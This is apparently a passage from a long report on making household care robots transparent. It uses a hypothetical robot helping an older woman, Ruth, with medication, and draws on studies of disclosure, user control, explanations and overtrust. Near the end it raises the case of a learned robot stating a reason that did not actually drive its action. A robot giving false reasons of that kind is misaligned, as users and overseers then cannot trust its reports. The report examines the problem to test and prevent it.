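The levels in IEEE 7001 also don't measure control, so a robot could reach the highest level for every group without letting Ruth change any of its rules. The standard contains no advice for designers on how to make a robot transparent, so the maker has to work out what to tell her.

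### Drafting the disclosure

A useful notice for Ruth could fit on two sheets of large print:

1. *What comes first.* The robot avoids hurting people. After that it respects Ruth's decisions, then brings her tablets on time, then saves its battery. If two of these conflict, the earlier one wins.
2. *What it will refuse.* It won't fetch a dose before it is due, carry anything hot or sharp, or hand over a packet if it can't match the label to the prescription. It will say which rule applies.
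3. *What it does without an instruction.* It sets out with the tablets at eight in the morning and eight in the evening. If it detects gas, it rings the emergency number even if Ruth tells it not to.
4. *Whom it contacts.* It tells nobody about a refused tablet unless Ruth chooses someone. If she falls and doesn't answer it for a minute, it rings her daughter and then an ambulance.
5. *What is controlling it.* A learned model moves the arm and recognises the packets. A person at the company can steer it only at times Ruth has booked, and a blue light stays on throughout.
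6. *Who wrote the rules and who can change them.* The maker wrote them. Ruth can change the times and the contacts, and her pharmacist can change the doses. Her daughter can change nothing unless Ruth allows it.
7. *How often it makes mistakes.* In tests it brought the right packet 999 times in 1,000 by daylight and 800 times in 1,000 under a weak lamp.
8. *What the last update changed.* After a refusal it now waits an hour before asking again, instead of ten minutes. It also has a new model for recognising packets, which the maker has not yet tested on the pharmacy's new boxes.

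The order of the goals is the most informative part of the first item. Hearing that her decision outranks the timetable tells Ruth what will happen when she says no. She would learn nothing from hearing only that the robot keeps people safe and respects their wishes, because nearly any maker would say that about its robot.

Refusals and overrides belong in separate items because they affect the user differently. If the robot refuses to fetch something, she can try to get it another way. If it calls the emergency number against her instructions, she can't undo the call, so she should know about that rule before she lets the robot in.

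Some evidence suggests that people want this kind of information. *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) explores robotic furniture for older people's homes. Participants often asked for a confirmation before a drawer closed or furniture moved, and they wanted the system to say what it was about to do and why. They welcomed unprompted help with routines such as taking medication, but otherwise preferred the system to wait for a request. Participants in *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of wellbeing robots, also wanted to know how a robot was developed, including who its makers had built it for and with. The study suggests letting people ask the robot frequently asked questions, which might suit Ruth better than two sheets of paper because she will probably lose them.

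The settings for remote operators and closed rooms give NEO's owners part of such a notice, and 1X also promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video. The fifth item is harder to fill in because, according to OODAloop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. The eighth would need regular rewriting, since the robot is supposed to gain abilities with every software update, according to The Robot Report.

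Updates to a learned controller are particularly hard to explain. An engineer who edits a written rule can state what changed, but retraining a model to fold towels better may also unintentionally change how it grips a medicine packet. The maker can't list every difference, but it can run the same tests on the old and new versions and tell Ruth about any result that got worse.

The notice has to leave out most of the rules, so the maker could leave out the embarrassing ones. A reasonable criterion is to include a rule if knowing about it could change what Ruth does or whether she would accept the robot. By that criterion, the notice would include the call to her daughter but not the arm's acceleration curve. Someone other than the maker should check the selection, since Ruth can't notice that a rule is missing if she has never heard of it.

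### Publishing the source code

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing a whole program, which would let a maker avoid these choices, is often neither sufficient nor necessary for holding automated decisions to account. They discuss decisions such as tax audits and visa lotteries, but most of their argument also applies to a robot in a kitchen.

Most users cannot read code, and even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. If the controller is learned, the code shows only how the maker trained the model, while the rule the robot follows came from the training data.

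The published program may also differ from the one the robot ran. Kroll and colleagues point out that even when a rule is public, people can still wonder whether anyone applied it to them. Ruth cannot check that the file on the maker's website was the one in her robot on Tuesday evening. Updates make this worse, because a version can be obsolete by the time someone has analysed it, and a system that learns from each decision changes faster than anyone could publish it.

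Users also can't predict a robot's every move from its code alone if the program includes randomness. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner programmed to move somewhat randomly. With fixed rules of motion, an unusual arrangement of furniture could trap it in a corner, and random turns help it get out.

Publication is often unnecessary because there are other ways to show that a system kept to its rules. Kroll and colleagues call the aim procedural regularity, which means making decisions under an announced set of rules and applying them consistently. One tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works rather like a sealed envelope. For Ruth's robot the steps might be:

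1. Before releasing an update, the maker computes a short digital fingerprint of the rule file and publishes it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the rules, but any alteration to the file would produce a different one.
2. The robot records what it sensed and what it decided.
3. Ruth complains that it rang her daughter when it shouldn't have.
4. An inspector obtains the file in confidence, checks it against the fingerprint, and runs it on the recorded inputs to see whether it produces the same call.

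The maker could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the rules led to the decision without revealing the rules to anyone, even the inspector. Both methods work best if engineers build them in from the start, and Kroll and colleagues think that designing a system for later review can achieve more than demanding openness once it is finished.

Neither method shows that a rule is good. If the maker had committed to a rule that sends every refusal to Ruth's insurer, the robot could follow it and pass the inspection. So Ruth still needs the plain-language notice, and somebody has to compare the notice with the file. The higher levels for certifiers in IEEE 7001 may include access to source code, because a certifier has the time and training to look for faults that Ruth would never find.

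### Secrecy, security and gaming

Makers have three common reasons for withholding rules: competitors might copy them, criminals might exploit them, and users might game them. In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine the concerns about copying and gaming for algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a school place. They think both concerns are sometimes valid, but that an organisation can also use them to hide poor work, so they would treat such claims as open to challenge.

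They define gaming as making yourself look more eligible for something than you are, and argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of it only if four conditions all hold. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure, the disclosure concerns features that people can change, changing them is worthwhile, and the change improves the result without making the person more eligible.

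Suppose that Ruth's robot is allowed to bring an extra painkiller early if she rates her pain at seven or more out of ten. Her rating is an imperfect measure of her pain, and she can easily say "seven" when her knees hurt no more than before. All four conditions hold, so there is a good case for telling only the pharmacist and the maker the threshold. But Ruth should still know that the robot uses her ratings to decide about painkillers. Otherwise, she may say "five" every evening to be brave and not understand why the robot never offers her an extra one.

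Few of the other rules raise this problem. Nobody gains an undeserved advantage by knowing that the robot stops when someone stands in its way. If Ruth learns that it reports a second refusal to her daughter, she might accept the second tablet and put it in a drawer. She would be protecting a decision that is hers to make, even though the maker may call this gaming, and her evasion would be good evidence that the rule was wrong. Cofone and Strandburg expressly exclude from gaming any strategic behaviour that avoids an unjustified result.

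Trade secrecy protects investment, and most of the cost of a learned controller comes from training it. A competitor with the weights could avoid much of that expense, but learning that Ruth's robot waits an hour after a refusal would save it almost nothing. Cofone and Strandburg argue that secrecy is socially useful only where disclosure would stop innovators from recovering an investment that others could exploit, and that an early lead in the market or other legal protection may be enough to recover it without secrecy. They also argue that makers can publish error rates without endangering trade secrets or inviting gaming. On that view, a maker may have a strong motive to hide the 800 in 1,000 figure but has no good commercial reason to do so.

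Security is a better reason for withholding information. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of transparency is often a first line of defence, and that transparency can also conflict with privacy. If the robot unlocks the front door for the nurse at nine, Ruth and the nurse should know, but a burglar could use that rule if it were published on a public website. The maker could publish that the robot can open doors and tell only Ruth when it does so. Cofone and Strandburg recommend more generally that different audiences receive different disclosures, such as error rates for everybody and code only for regulators.

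### Who sets the rules

The notice could be true and clear and still describe behaviour Ruth doesn't want. End-user programming lets the person who lives with a robot specify its behaviour through settings, simple rules or demonstration. Ruth might set the contact for refusals to "nobody", add the rule "if I'm asleep at eight, come back at nine", and guide the robot's arm once to show where she likes her glass.

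Yang and colleagues investigated how different divisions of control affect people's sense of agency. They recruited 21 people at an American university, 18 women and three men, all between 18 and 34 and nearly all with some college education. The participants watched a 90-second video of Stretch, a real household robot, and then read about four versions of it:

- a fully independent robot that takes commands and can also start chores when it sees a need;
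- a robot that learns from the user's demonstrations, with a hand controller for taking over if the user is dissatisfied;
- a robot that a professional steers from a distance, and can log in to whenever it is on;
- a robot that the user steers.

For each version, they rated six statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statements covered control, intention, the predictability of outcomes, free will, decision-making and responsibility. The researchers averaged the six ratings and fitted a statistical model that accounted for some people giving consistently higher ratings than others.

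The model starts from 3.365 for the robot that the user steers. Independent operation changes the predicted rating by -0.865, and the involvement of a third party, either as programmer or as operator, changes it by -1.996. A third number, the interaction of +0.980, applies when both are present. The predictions are therefore:

| Robot | Change from the user-steered robot | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
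| The user steers it | 0 | 3.365 |
| The user programs it | -0.865 | 2.500 |
| The maker programs it | -0.865 - 1.996 + 0.980 = -1.881 | 1.484 |
| A third party steers it | -1.996 | 1.369 |

The predicted rating rises by 1.016 when the user, rather than the maker, programs the robot, although the robot acts independently in both cases. When a third party is involved, the robot's independence makes little difference. The effects of -0.865 and +0.980 add up to only 0.115, and the ratings of those two robots did not differ significantly. For people worried about losing control, who sets the rules seems to matter more than whether a human operates the robot directly.

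Yang and colleagues write that the user-programmed robot "highly preserved" the sense of agency, but its rating of 2.5 is below the midpoint of the five-point scale they describe. The robot did much better than the alternatives that involve a third party, but people still didn't feel firmly in control. The interaction may also be partly an effect of the scale, because without the interaction the predicted rating for the maker's robot would be 0.504, and the lowest possible rating was 1.

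The descriptions also differed in ways other than who had programmed the robot. The user-programmed robot came with a controller for taking over, so some of its advantage may have come from the controller rather than the programming. The maker's robot could start chores on its own, which might have put people off no matter who had programmed it.

Ratings were also higher when participants' written answers showed that they trusted the third party. The model adds 1.250 for this trust, which brings the rating for the robot with a remote operator to 2.619, slightly above that of the user-programmed robot. Yet trusting an operator gives the user no extra control. Some participants also said that deciding to buy and use the robot would increase their sense of agency. Ruth's daughter paid for Ruth's robot, so Ruth might not get even that increase.

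In the second half of the survey, participants ranked the four robots for household tasks, and their rankings depended on the risk. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they preferred the two independent robots. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often put the user-steered robot first but disagreed about the rest. Some wanted a human operator for company, but those who mentioned distrusting third parties all ranked the user-programmed robot above the remote operator.

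One of the two riskiest tasks, fetching prescribed medication from the kitchen for a user recovering from surgery, was very similar to Ruth's. The other was making a snack for a child with allergies. In both, participants overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully independent robot last. They also wanted more involvement when helped by a robot than by a person.

Steering the robot would be a poor solution for Ruth, who might find the cupboard harder to reach with a hand controller than on foot. Some participants also doubted their ability to control the robot. It might be better for the robot to fetch the packet on its own, hold it where she can read the label, and wait for her to say yes. She would then control the step where a mistake could harm her. Yang and colleagues didn't test such a mix of robot and user control, but they recommend it for further research.

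The study was small, its participants were mostly young women, and they rated robots they had never used. It also didn't test disclosure by showing some participants more of a robot's rules than others, so the results don't show whether Ruth would feel more in control after reading the notice. They support giving her settings to change, but only indirectly, since how much control people feel they have can differ from how much they actually have.

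Older people may want a different kind of control. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), care-home residents wanted a voice in which of the robot's services they would use. But one was reluctant to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it too much. If a maker gives Ruth a blank screen for writing rules, she may leave it blank, or her daughter may fill it in. Three or four well-chosen questions on the first day would probably help her more.

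Teaching a robot by demonstration is easier than writing rules, but the robot stores the lesson in a learned model that the user can't read. If Ruth shows the robot how to carry her glass, she may have taught it to keep the glass upright, or only to follow that particular path across the carpet. She has more control over the robot than before but may be less able to predict what it will do, so she should watch a trial run with an empty glass.

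### Settings that should stay fixed

Ruth should not be able to change some settings, most obviously those that protect other people. If she could raise the arm's speed or grip force, a visiting grandchild would share the risk without having agreed to it. The same applies to the gas alarm and the light that shows guests a remote operator is watching.

Ruth should also be unable to switch off the functions that keep her in control, such as the stop command and the list of who changed which setting. The person most likely to disable them is someone else using her password, so the restriction protects her even if it may seem paternalistic. If her daughter made herself the contact for refusals and could then erase the record of the change, Ruth's right to choose that contact would be worth little. The law may also restrict changes to safety settings.

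It is difficult to decide whether Ruth should be able to change her doses. She could double one by accident and might not be able to undo the result, which is a good reason to let only the pharmacist change them. If she can walk to the cupboard, the robot's refusal to bring a second tablet only withholds its help, but otherwise the rule about what the robot may carry also determines what she may take.

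In the elder-care study, all the groups put residents' autonomy ahead of care, and a relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". Safety was harder to reconcile with autonomy, and the study encourages designers to look for solutions that protect both. One solution for Ruth's robot is to give her a way to challenge each fixed rule. When the robot refuses to bring the tablet, it could name the rule, say that the pharmacist set it, and offer to ring the pharmacist at once.

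## Explaining actions while the robot works

When the robot stops in the kitchen doorway with a packet in its gripper, it may have found a problem with the label, be waiting for Ruth to move her chair, or have broken down. She should do something different in each case, and a notice she read on the first day won't help her much to tell which it is. To help her, a designer has to decide what the robot should convey, when, through which channel and in how much detail.

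### What to convey

One way to sort the possible content starts from situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, built a model on this idea for the US Army. It lists what a robot should convey to support each part:

| Level | What the robot conveys | What Ruth's robot might say |
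|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | "I'm fetching your eight o'clock tablet." |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it is working under | "I've stopped because this label doesn't match your prescription." |
| 3 | Its forecast, the chance of success and any uncertainty | "The pharmacist can bring the right packet by ten. I often misread labels in this light." |

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues that added these levels one at a time. Participants watched a simulated landscape for threats while monitoring a robotic mule that carried a squad's supplies. Each participant used four displays. The simplest showed the robot's surroundings, resources and goal. The second added the main motive for its actions, such as saving time. The third added its predictions, and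 the fourth added how uncertain its information was.

When the display included predictions, participants understood the robot's reasons better than when it gave only the motive, and they could better predict what the robot would do next. They also reported the most trust in it. Neither their knowledge of its current state nor their workload differed significantly between displays. Showing uncertainty brought no further benefit.

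That null result may not apply to Ruth. The review suggests that the participants didn't need the extra information for their task, and it cites other experiments in which people and machines performed better together when the people knew how unsure the machine was. In one, by Helldin and colleagues, information about the sensors' accuracy helped people classify targets correctly, although they took longer and had a heavier workload. Ruth could use such information because she can read the label herself when the robot can't.

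The robot needs a sound basis for any figure it gives. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that AI agents often judge their own confidence poorly, so stating it may mislead users, and proposes testing whether measured reliability would be more useful to them. For example, "I get one packet in five wrong in this light" can come from the maker's test record, while "I'm 80 per cent sure" may have little basis.

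Specific evidence may be more useful than a confidence score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions together with an AI. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict when people switched answers, but explanations that cited particular evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. The study didn't use robots, but its result suggests that Ruth's robot should say, "I can read the name on the packet but not the strength," so that she knows which part of the label to check.

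Giving reasons also lets users correct the robot. The 2018 review describes an agent that plans around three constraints and a human who knows that one of them no longer matters. If Ruth's robot says that it is waiting because the kitchen floor is wet, she can tell it that the floor dried an hour ago. Lyons (2013) writes in *Being Transparent about Transparency* that the robot should also convey which tasks it is responsible for and which it leaves to the human. Otherwise, expiry dates could go unchecked because Ruth assumes that the robot checks them and its designers assumed that she would.

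*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) examined what explanations people wanted from a robot that helped with daily kitchen cleaning. Participants preferred concise explanations that stated the intention behind a confusing action and the relevant circumstances. Belief-desire-intention software represents beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly, so a program can look up the ones it needs for an explanation, which it can't do with a learned controller.

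### Before, during or after the action

An explanation protects Ruth's choices best if it comes before the action, while she can still object. If the robot says "I'm going to ring your daughter" rather than "I've rung your daughter", she has time to say no. Advance notice matters most when nobody can undo the action, and the law may also require it of some machines. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) likewise want robots to signal their intent early enough for people to respond.

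A robot that announced every action would soon become tiresome. In the kitchen-cleaning study, the more an action surprised people, the more they wanted an explanation. So the robot could make its usual trip in silence and speak when it departs from the routine. But its designers have to guess what will surprise Ruth. Almost everything will in the first week, while after a year she may be surprised only if the robot doesn't come.

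During a longer task, an explanation can show whether odd behaviour is a fault. Lyons gives the example of a rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows it is looking for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who believes it is flying back to base will suspect a problem. Similarly, a robot standing still in front of Ruth's cupboard might be reading a label or stuck.

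Explanations after the event can teach people about the robot and repair their trust in it. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people controlled robots in two trials and reviewed their performance in between. They performed better in the second trial, though practice alone may explain part of the gain. Ruth could similarly watch a short replay of the trip that went wrong.

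The evidence on repairing trust is harder to interpret. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compared two groups of 19 people whose trust ratings had fallen sharply after something the robot did. By the ninth rating, the group that received an explanation had almost returned to its earlier level, with a mean of 7.89, while the other group had reached only 6.21. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested facial and audio expressions after errors. People felt better about the interaction, but the expressions only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. Pessimistic participants gave more weight to seeing the robot correct the mistake.

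The pessimists had a point, because if new packaging caused Tuesday's mistake, it will probably cause another on Wednesday, and Ruth's trust should stay low until somebody fixes the fault. A good explanation would tell her which trips to worry about. Lyons describes a study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) in which people used an imperfect automated aid to find targets in pictures of woodland. Those who learned why the aid made mistakes regained their trust more quickly and also became better at judging how far to trust it.

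Explanations can also affect whom people blame. *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) was an early study of how a robot's independence and its explanations of unexpected behaviour affected credit and blame. Later accounts of its result conflict. According to Lyons, explanations led people to blame the robot more and others less, especially when the robot was more independent. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) cites the same experiment for nearly the opposite, that transparency reduces the credit and blame people give the robot and increases what they give humans. A designer shouldn't count on either effect. The direction matters because if Ruth blames herself for a wrong packet, she is unlikely to report the fault.

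### Light, movement, screen or speech

The Bath researchers ran the best-known test of a screen with their live display, though the experiments are almost a decade old. R5, the small tracked robot with six drives, searches a space for humans. In the online pilot study, 45 people watched a five-minute video of it. Twenty-two saw only the robot, and 23 also saw a diagram of its plan, in which each drive lit up as it took effect. In a second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a Bristol science centre watched the real robot beside a large monitor, which showed the plan to 27 of them.

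All participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. One researcher marked the answers out of six without knowing who had seen the plan. Participants also said whether they understood the robot's objective and whether they thought the robot was thinking.

| Measure | Video, no plan | Video, with plan | In person, no plan | In person, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
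| Accuracy of description (out of 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display nearly doubled accuracy in both experiments, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. But participants who saw it still averaged only a little over half marks. Without the display, some observers thought R5 was mapping the room, or hoping to throw something into a bucket that happened to be there. According to an account of the online experiment in The Conversation, the people who made such guesses were mostly graduates in professional jobs.

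People's own reports were a poor measure of how well they understood the robot. In the online experiment, those who saw the plan described the robot's objective much more accurately, but they were hardly more likely to say that they understood it. A maker that only asked users whether they understood what the robot was doing would have missed most of the benefit of showing the plan.

Video viewers who could see R5's plan were also more likely to believe that the robot was thinking. Wortham and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the number of steps in the plan surprised viewers, because people consider moving around a room easy. Among people who saw the robot in person, the difference was much smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

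The participants only watched R5 for a few minutes and didn't have to rely on it for anything, so the studies measure only understanding. Ruth also can't watch a screen and the robot at once, and she may not be able to read the screen from her chair. Speech is an alternative. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot describe aloud the behaviour it was selecting, and found that this improved understanding about as much as the display did. Wortham's thesis, *Using Other Minds*, reports that spoken and visual versions both helped across a diverse international sample.

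Speech carries less information than a screen, however. Theodorou and colleagues point out that a robot with this kind of plan may call on the plan's elements thousands of times a minute, far more than it could read aloud. Speech can also embarrass people. Ruth may not want a visitor to hear which tablets she takes. A light is more discreet and people can see it from across the room, but they have to learn what it means, so it suits one or two simple messages, such as "a remote operator is watching".

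Movement can reveal what a robot is about to do without a word. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish its legibility, or how quickly and clearly it reveals the robot's goal, from its predictability, or how well it matches what someone who already knows the goal expects. They measure legibility by estimating, at each moment, the probability that an observer assigns to the robot's true goal, and then taking an average that gives more weight to the early moments:

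legibility = sum of (weight × probability) ÷ sum of weights

If Ruth's morning and evening boxes stand side by side and the robot reaches straight for the evening one, she might put the chance that it is reaching for that box at 0.5 after one second, 0.6 after two and 0.9 after three. If the arm first swings out to the evening box's side, her estimates might be 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three estimates, the straight reach scores (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9) ÷ 6 = 0.60 and the wider one (2.1 + 1.8 + 0.95) ÷ 6 = 0.81. Most of the gain comes in the first two seconds, when Ruth can still say "stop" before the gripper closes.

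A wider swing could also make Ruth jump, because she knows how people normally reach into cupboards and might not expect an arm to loop towards her. Pagliarani and colleagues accept that exaggerated movement can be more legible but less predictable. They want the robot to communicate mainly through movement, with other cues to clarify whatever remains ambiguous. Movement can show Ruth which box the robot is reaching for, but she would need words to learn why it chose that one.

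### How much detail

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, October 2026) compared three amounts of explanation on a four-legged robot fitted with a harness handle so that it could lead people like a guide dog. A language model turned information from the robot's camera and route planner into spoken remarks of about eight words, such as "Clear path ahead. Chair left 1.7m away. Continue forward." Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks.

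The participants walked along an indoor hallway with chairs and pedestrians in it, twice with each of three designs:

- remarks about obstacles only, every three seconds;
- remarks about obstacles and the planned route, every three seconds;
- remarks about obstacles and the planned route, every two seconds, drawing on more camera frames.

After each walk, they rated the explanations and their trust in the robot on five-point scales. The second design did best, scoring 3.74 for satisfaction with its explanations, compared with 3.30 for obstacles alone and 3.26 for the more frequent version. For trust, it scored 3.81, compared with 3.49 for the more frequent version. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the difference in satisfaction between the two versions with route information was statistically significant. Those versions differed in both the number of camera frames and the frequency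 of remarks, so their effects can't be fully separated.

Sighted participants found the robot's frequent remarks excessive, but the two blind or visually impaired participants didn't report this, perhaps because they needed constant updates in an unfamiliar place. These two also preferred words such as "near" to the exact distances that some sighted participants liked. Two people are a very small sample, but they are the kind of users the robot is for, and sighted people in eye masks may be poor substitutes for them.

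Both of them praised the robot's definite manner, and one said "it wasn't guessing". But both designs with route information sometimes announced a turn that didn't exist, and some participants had minor collisions with walls or beams that the object detector had missed. Its confident tone made people feel safe but didn't make the robot more accurate. Trust and satisfaction were very strongly correlated (0.949), but Young and colleagues didn't measure whether people followed the robot when it was right and resisted it when it was wrong.

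Extra information doesn't always add to people's workload. The mule's users reported no increase, and *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* found that transparency in automated collision avoidance affected people's situation awareness and performance but not their mental workload. A summary may even reduce workload. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), high-level indicators lowered people's workload and helped them react faster when they had to change how independently a robot was working.

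The right amount of explanation depends partly on the user's knowledge. Theodorou and colleagues cite evidence that people without a technical background neither understand nor remember raw sensor information, although they can grasp the basic ideas of machine learning. They suggest that some users need only a progress bar for the task. The Conversation's article proposes letting users turn the detail up or down as they get to know a robot's tasks. Ruth's robot could give one short sentence when something unusual happens and say more if she asks why.

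### Higher trust and better reliance

A robot can win people's trust without helping them do better at a task. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked people to solve two puzzles with Misty, a small social robot that ran without human control. Some participants had a responsive Misty that offered help unprompted, acknowledged that the task was hard and encouraged them when they seemed frustrated. For the others, Misty mostly gave direct answers when asked.

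People trusted the responsive robot significantly more if they and the robot could understand each other's speech reasonably well, but they weren't reliably more accurate at the puzzles. In the second puzzle, Misty didn't know the solution and couldn't see the clues, so it could only offer general advice on reasoning. Heron and Lau present this small pilot as exploratory, partly because dropouts had disturbed the random assignment. Still, its results are a reason not to judge an explanation by how much people trust the robot afterwards.

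Explanations can have a similar effect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) discusses experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and didn't weigh its content. In one medical study, detailed and fluent explanations from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to its recommendations even when they were wrong. A robot that usually explains itself well may therefore be most dangerous when it picks up the wrong packet, because the user may not question it.

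*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) shows that people may rely on a robot even after they have seen it fail. In this Georgia Tech experiment, a robot first guided 26 people in an ordinary navigation task, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and all 26 people followed the robot.

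In follow-up studies, the researchers could get people to stop following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture, The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports. The researchers considered several explanations, including that the participants, mostly young students, knew they weren't in real danger, were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. CBS News adds that people were less inclined to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency.

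The Georgia Tech studies didn't test explanations, but they suggest that telling Ruth about last week's mistakes may not be enough. A warning is more likely to work if it comes when she has to decide.

Invented figures can illustrate the difference between trust and reliance. Suppose Ruth's robot makes 100 evening trips under the weak kitchen lamp and brings the wrong packet on 20 of them, as the maker's tests would suggest. One design adds a warning light, which comes on for 15 of the 20 wrong packets and 10 of the 80 right ones. Another design has the robot say, "Here you are, Ruth, I've found just the right one," on every trip. Ruth checks the label and corrects any mistake when the light comes on, and otherwise takes the packet without checking.

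| What Ruth does | Packets checked | Wrong packets left | Needless checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the friendly explanation | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Checks 25 packets at random | 25 | 15 on average | 20 on average |
| Checks when the warning light comes on | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Checks every packet | 100 | 0 | 80 |

The friendly explanation leaves all 20 mistakes in place, however highly Ruth rates it for trust. The warning light reduces them to five but leads to ten needless checks. It works well because it comes on mostly for trips with mistakes, whereas the same number of random checks would catch only about five mistakes.

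How useful the light is also depends on how bad the mistakes are. Suppose a wrong packet is *c* times as bad as checking one packet. Measured in checks, the total burden is 25 + 5*c* for following the light, 20*c* for trusting the explanation, and 100 for checking every packet. The light is better than trusting the explanation when *c* is above about 1.7, but checking every packet is best when *c* is above 15. A wrong tablet is surely worse for Ruth than reading 15 labels, so she should read every label in the evening if she can. The light is most useful if she can't or won't.

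The light could even leave her worse off. If she used to catch 16 of the 20 mistakes by reading most of the labels, she would go from missing four to missing five once she checked only when the light came on. A maker therefore has to compare a new cue with what people did before, not only with what happens when they trust the robot blindly.

Robot studies often lack the figures readers need to tell whether the robots deserved the trust that people placed in them. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of how people and robots interpret each other's minds. None reported how many interactions had succeeded and how many had failed.

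### Testing a design

A maker could test Ruth's warning light with volunteers of about her age, using sweets in place of tablets:

1. Assign the volunteers at random to a robot with the warning light, one with the friendly explanation or one with neither.
2. Plant a known number of wrong packets, including some that the light misses, and have the light come on for some correct ones.
3. Record whether the volunteer accepts, checks or refuses each packet.
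4. Stop a few trips without notice, hide the robot and ask what it was doing, why, and what it would have done next.
5. Measure how long people take to respond, how hard they find the task, and how often they miss something else, such as a ringing telephone.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared full explanations with contrastive ones, which tell people why a system did one thing rather than another. It also included a group that received no explanation. Such a group is easy to forget, but a study without one can show only which explanation people prefer, not whether explaining helped.

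People show overtrust when they accept wrong packets without checking, and undertrust when they refuse correct packets or check them without reason. Volunteers who follow the warning light exactly accept five of every 20 wrong packets, or 25 per cent, while those who rely wholly on the friendly explanation accept them all. The maker should count the ten checks that the light prompts by mistake separately, because they result from a fault in the light. It should also watch whether people start to ignore the light, since two in five of its warnings are false. If they heed only nine of the 15 true warnings, 11 wrong packets get through.

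Stopping the task to ask people questions is an established way to test what they know. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) contrasts it with questionnaires on which people rate their own awareness. A maker needs both, because a volunteer who feels well informed but gives wrong answers is in more danger than one who knows that she is confused.

Overload is likely if extra remarks make people slower, lower their scores on the questions or cause them to miss warnings. Self-reported workload can provide further evidence. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) used NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that combines six kinds of demand into a score from 0 to 100. It also measured trust, situation awareness and performance in the same people. The performance measures were practical outcomes, such as how long a computer server stayed overheated,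 so liking the robot could not by itself raise the score.

The test should include long runs without mistakes. People who get a wrong packet on every fifth trip will stay alert, but Ruth may stop looking after forty evenings without a mistake. The test should also include time pressure, given how people behaved in the smoke. The maker should repeat it after a few weeks, when the novelty has worn off.

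The right repair would depend on the results. If the robot overloads people, the maker can cut the routine remarks. If people refuse good packets by daylight, the maker can show them the daylight test record. If people trust the robot too much, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends steps that force them to check, and the study of facial and audio expressions suggests that a robot should start asking for confirmation after repeated errors. Ruth's robot could hold on to the packet in the evening until she has read the strength aloud. She might find this a nuisance, so the maker should explain the reason and let her choose whether the robot also does it in the morning.

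## Testing whether a learned robot's stated reasons drive its actions

Suppose Ruth's robot stops at the cupboard and says, "I've stopped because this label doesn't match your prescription." If that is true, she should ring the pharmacist. If the arm stopped because a shadow fell across the shelf, she will call for nothing and come to believe that the robot can catch a wrong packet. By Páez's standard for medicine, the robot shouldn't give that reason unless it is true. Learned controllers have no readable rules to check a stated reason against, but some now write out reasons before they move, and researchers have begun to test whether those reasons affect the movement.

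### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

A VLA usually starts out as a vision-language model, which has learned from internet data to write text about pictures. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, build on a model called OpenVLA, which chooses a movement roughly like this:

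1. An image encoder turns the camera picture into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. The instruction, such as "bring the evening tablets", also becomes tokens.
3. The language model reads both and predicts seven more tokens: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.
4. Each of these tokens stands for one of 256 small ranges of movement, which software converts into a command to the motors.
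5. The arm moves slightly, the camera takes another picture, and the process starts again.

If one token covered sideways movement from 5 cm left to 5 cm right, each range would be about 0.4 mm wide. An engineer could see that the model had chosen to move 5 mm to the right, but not why.

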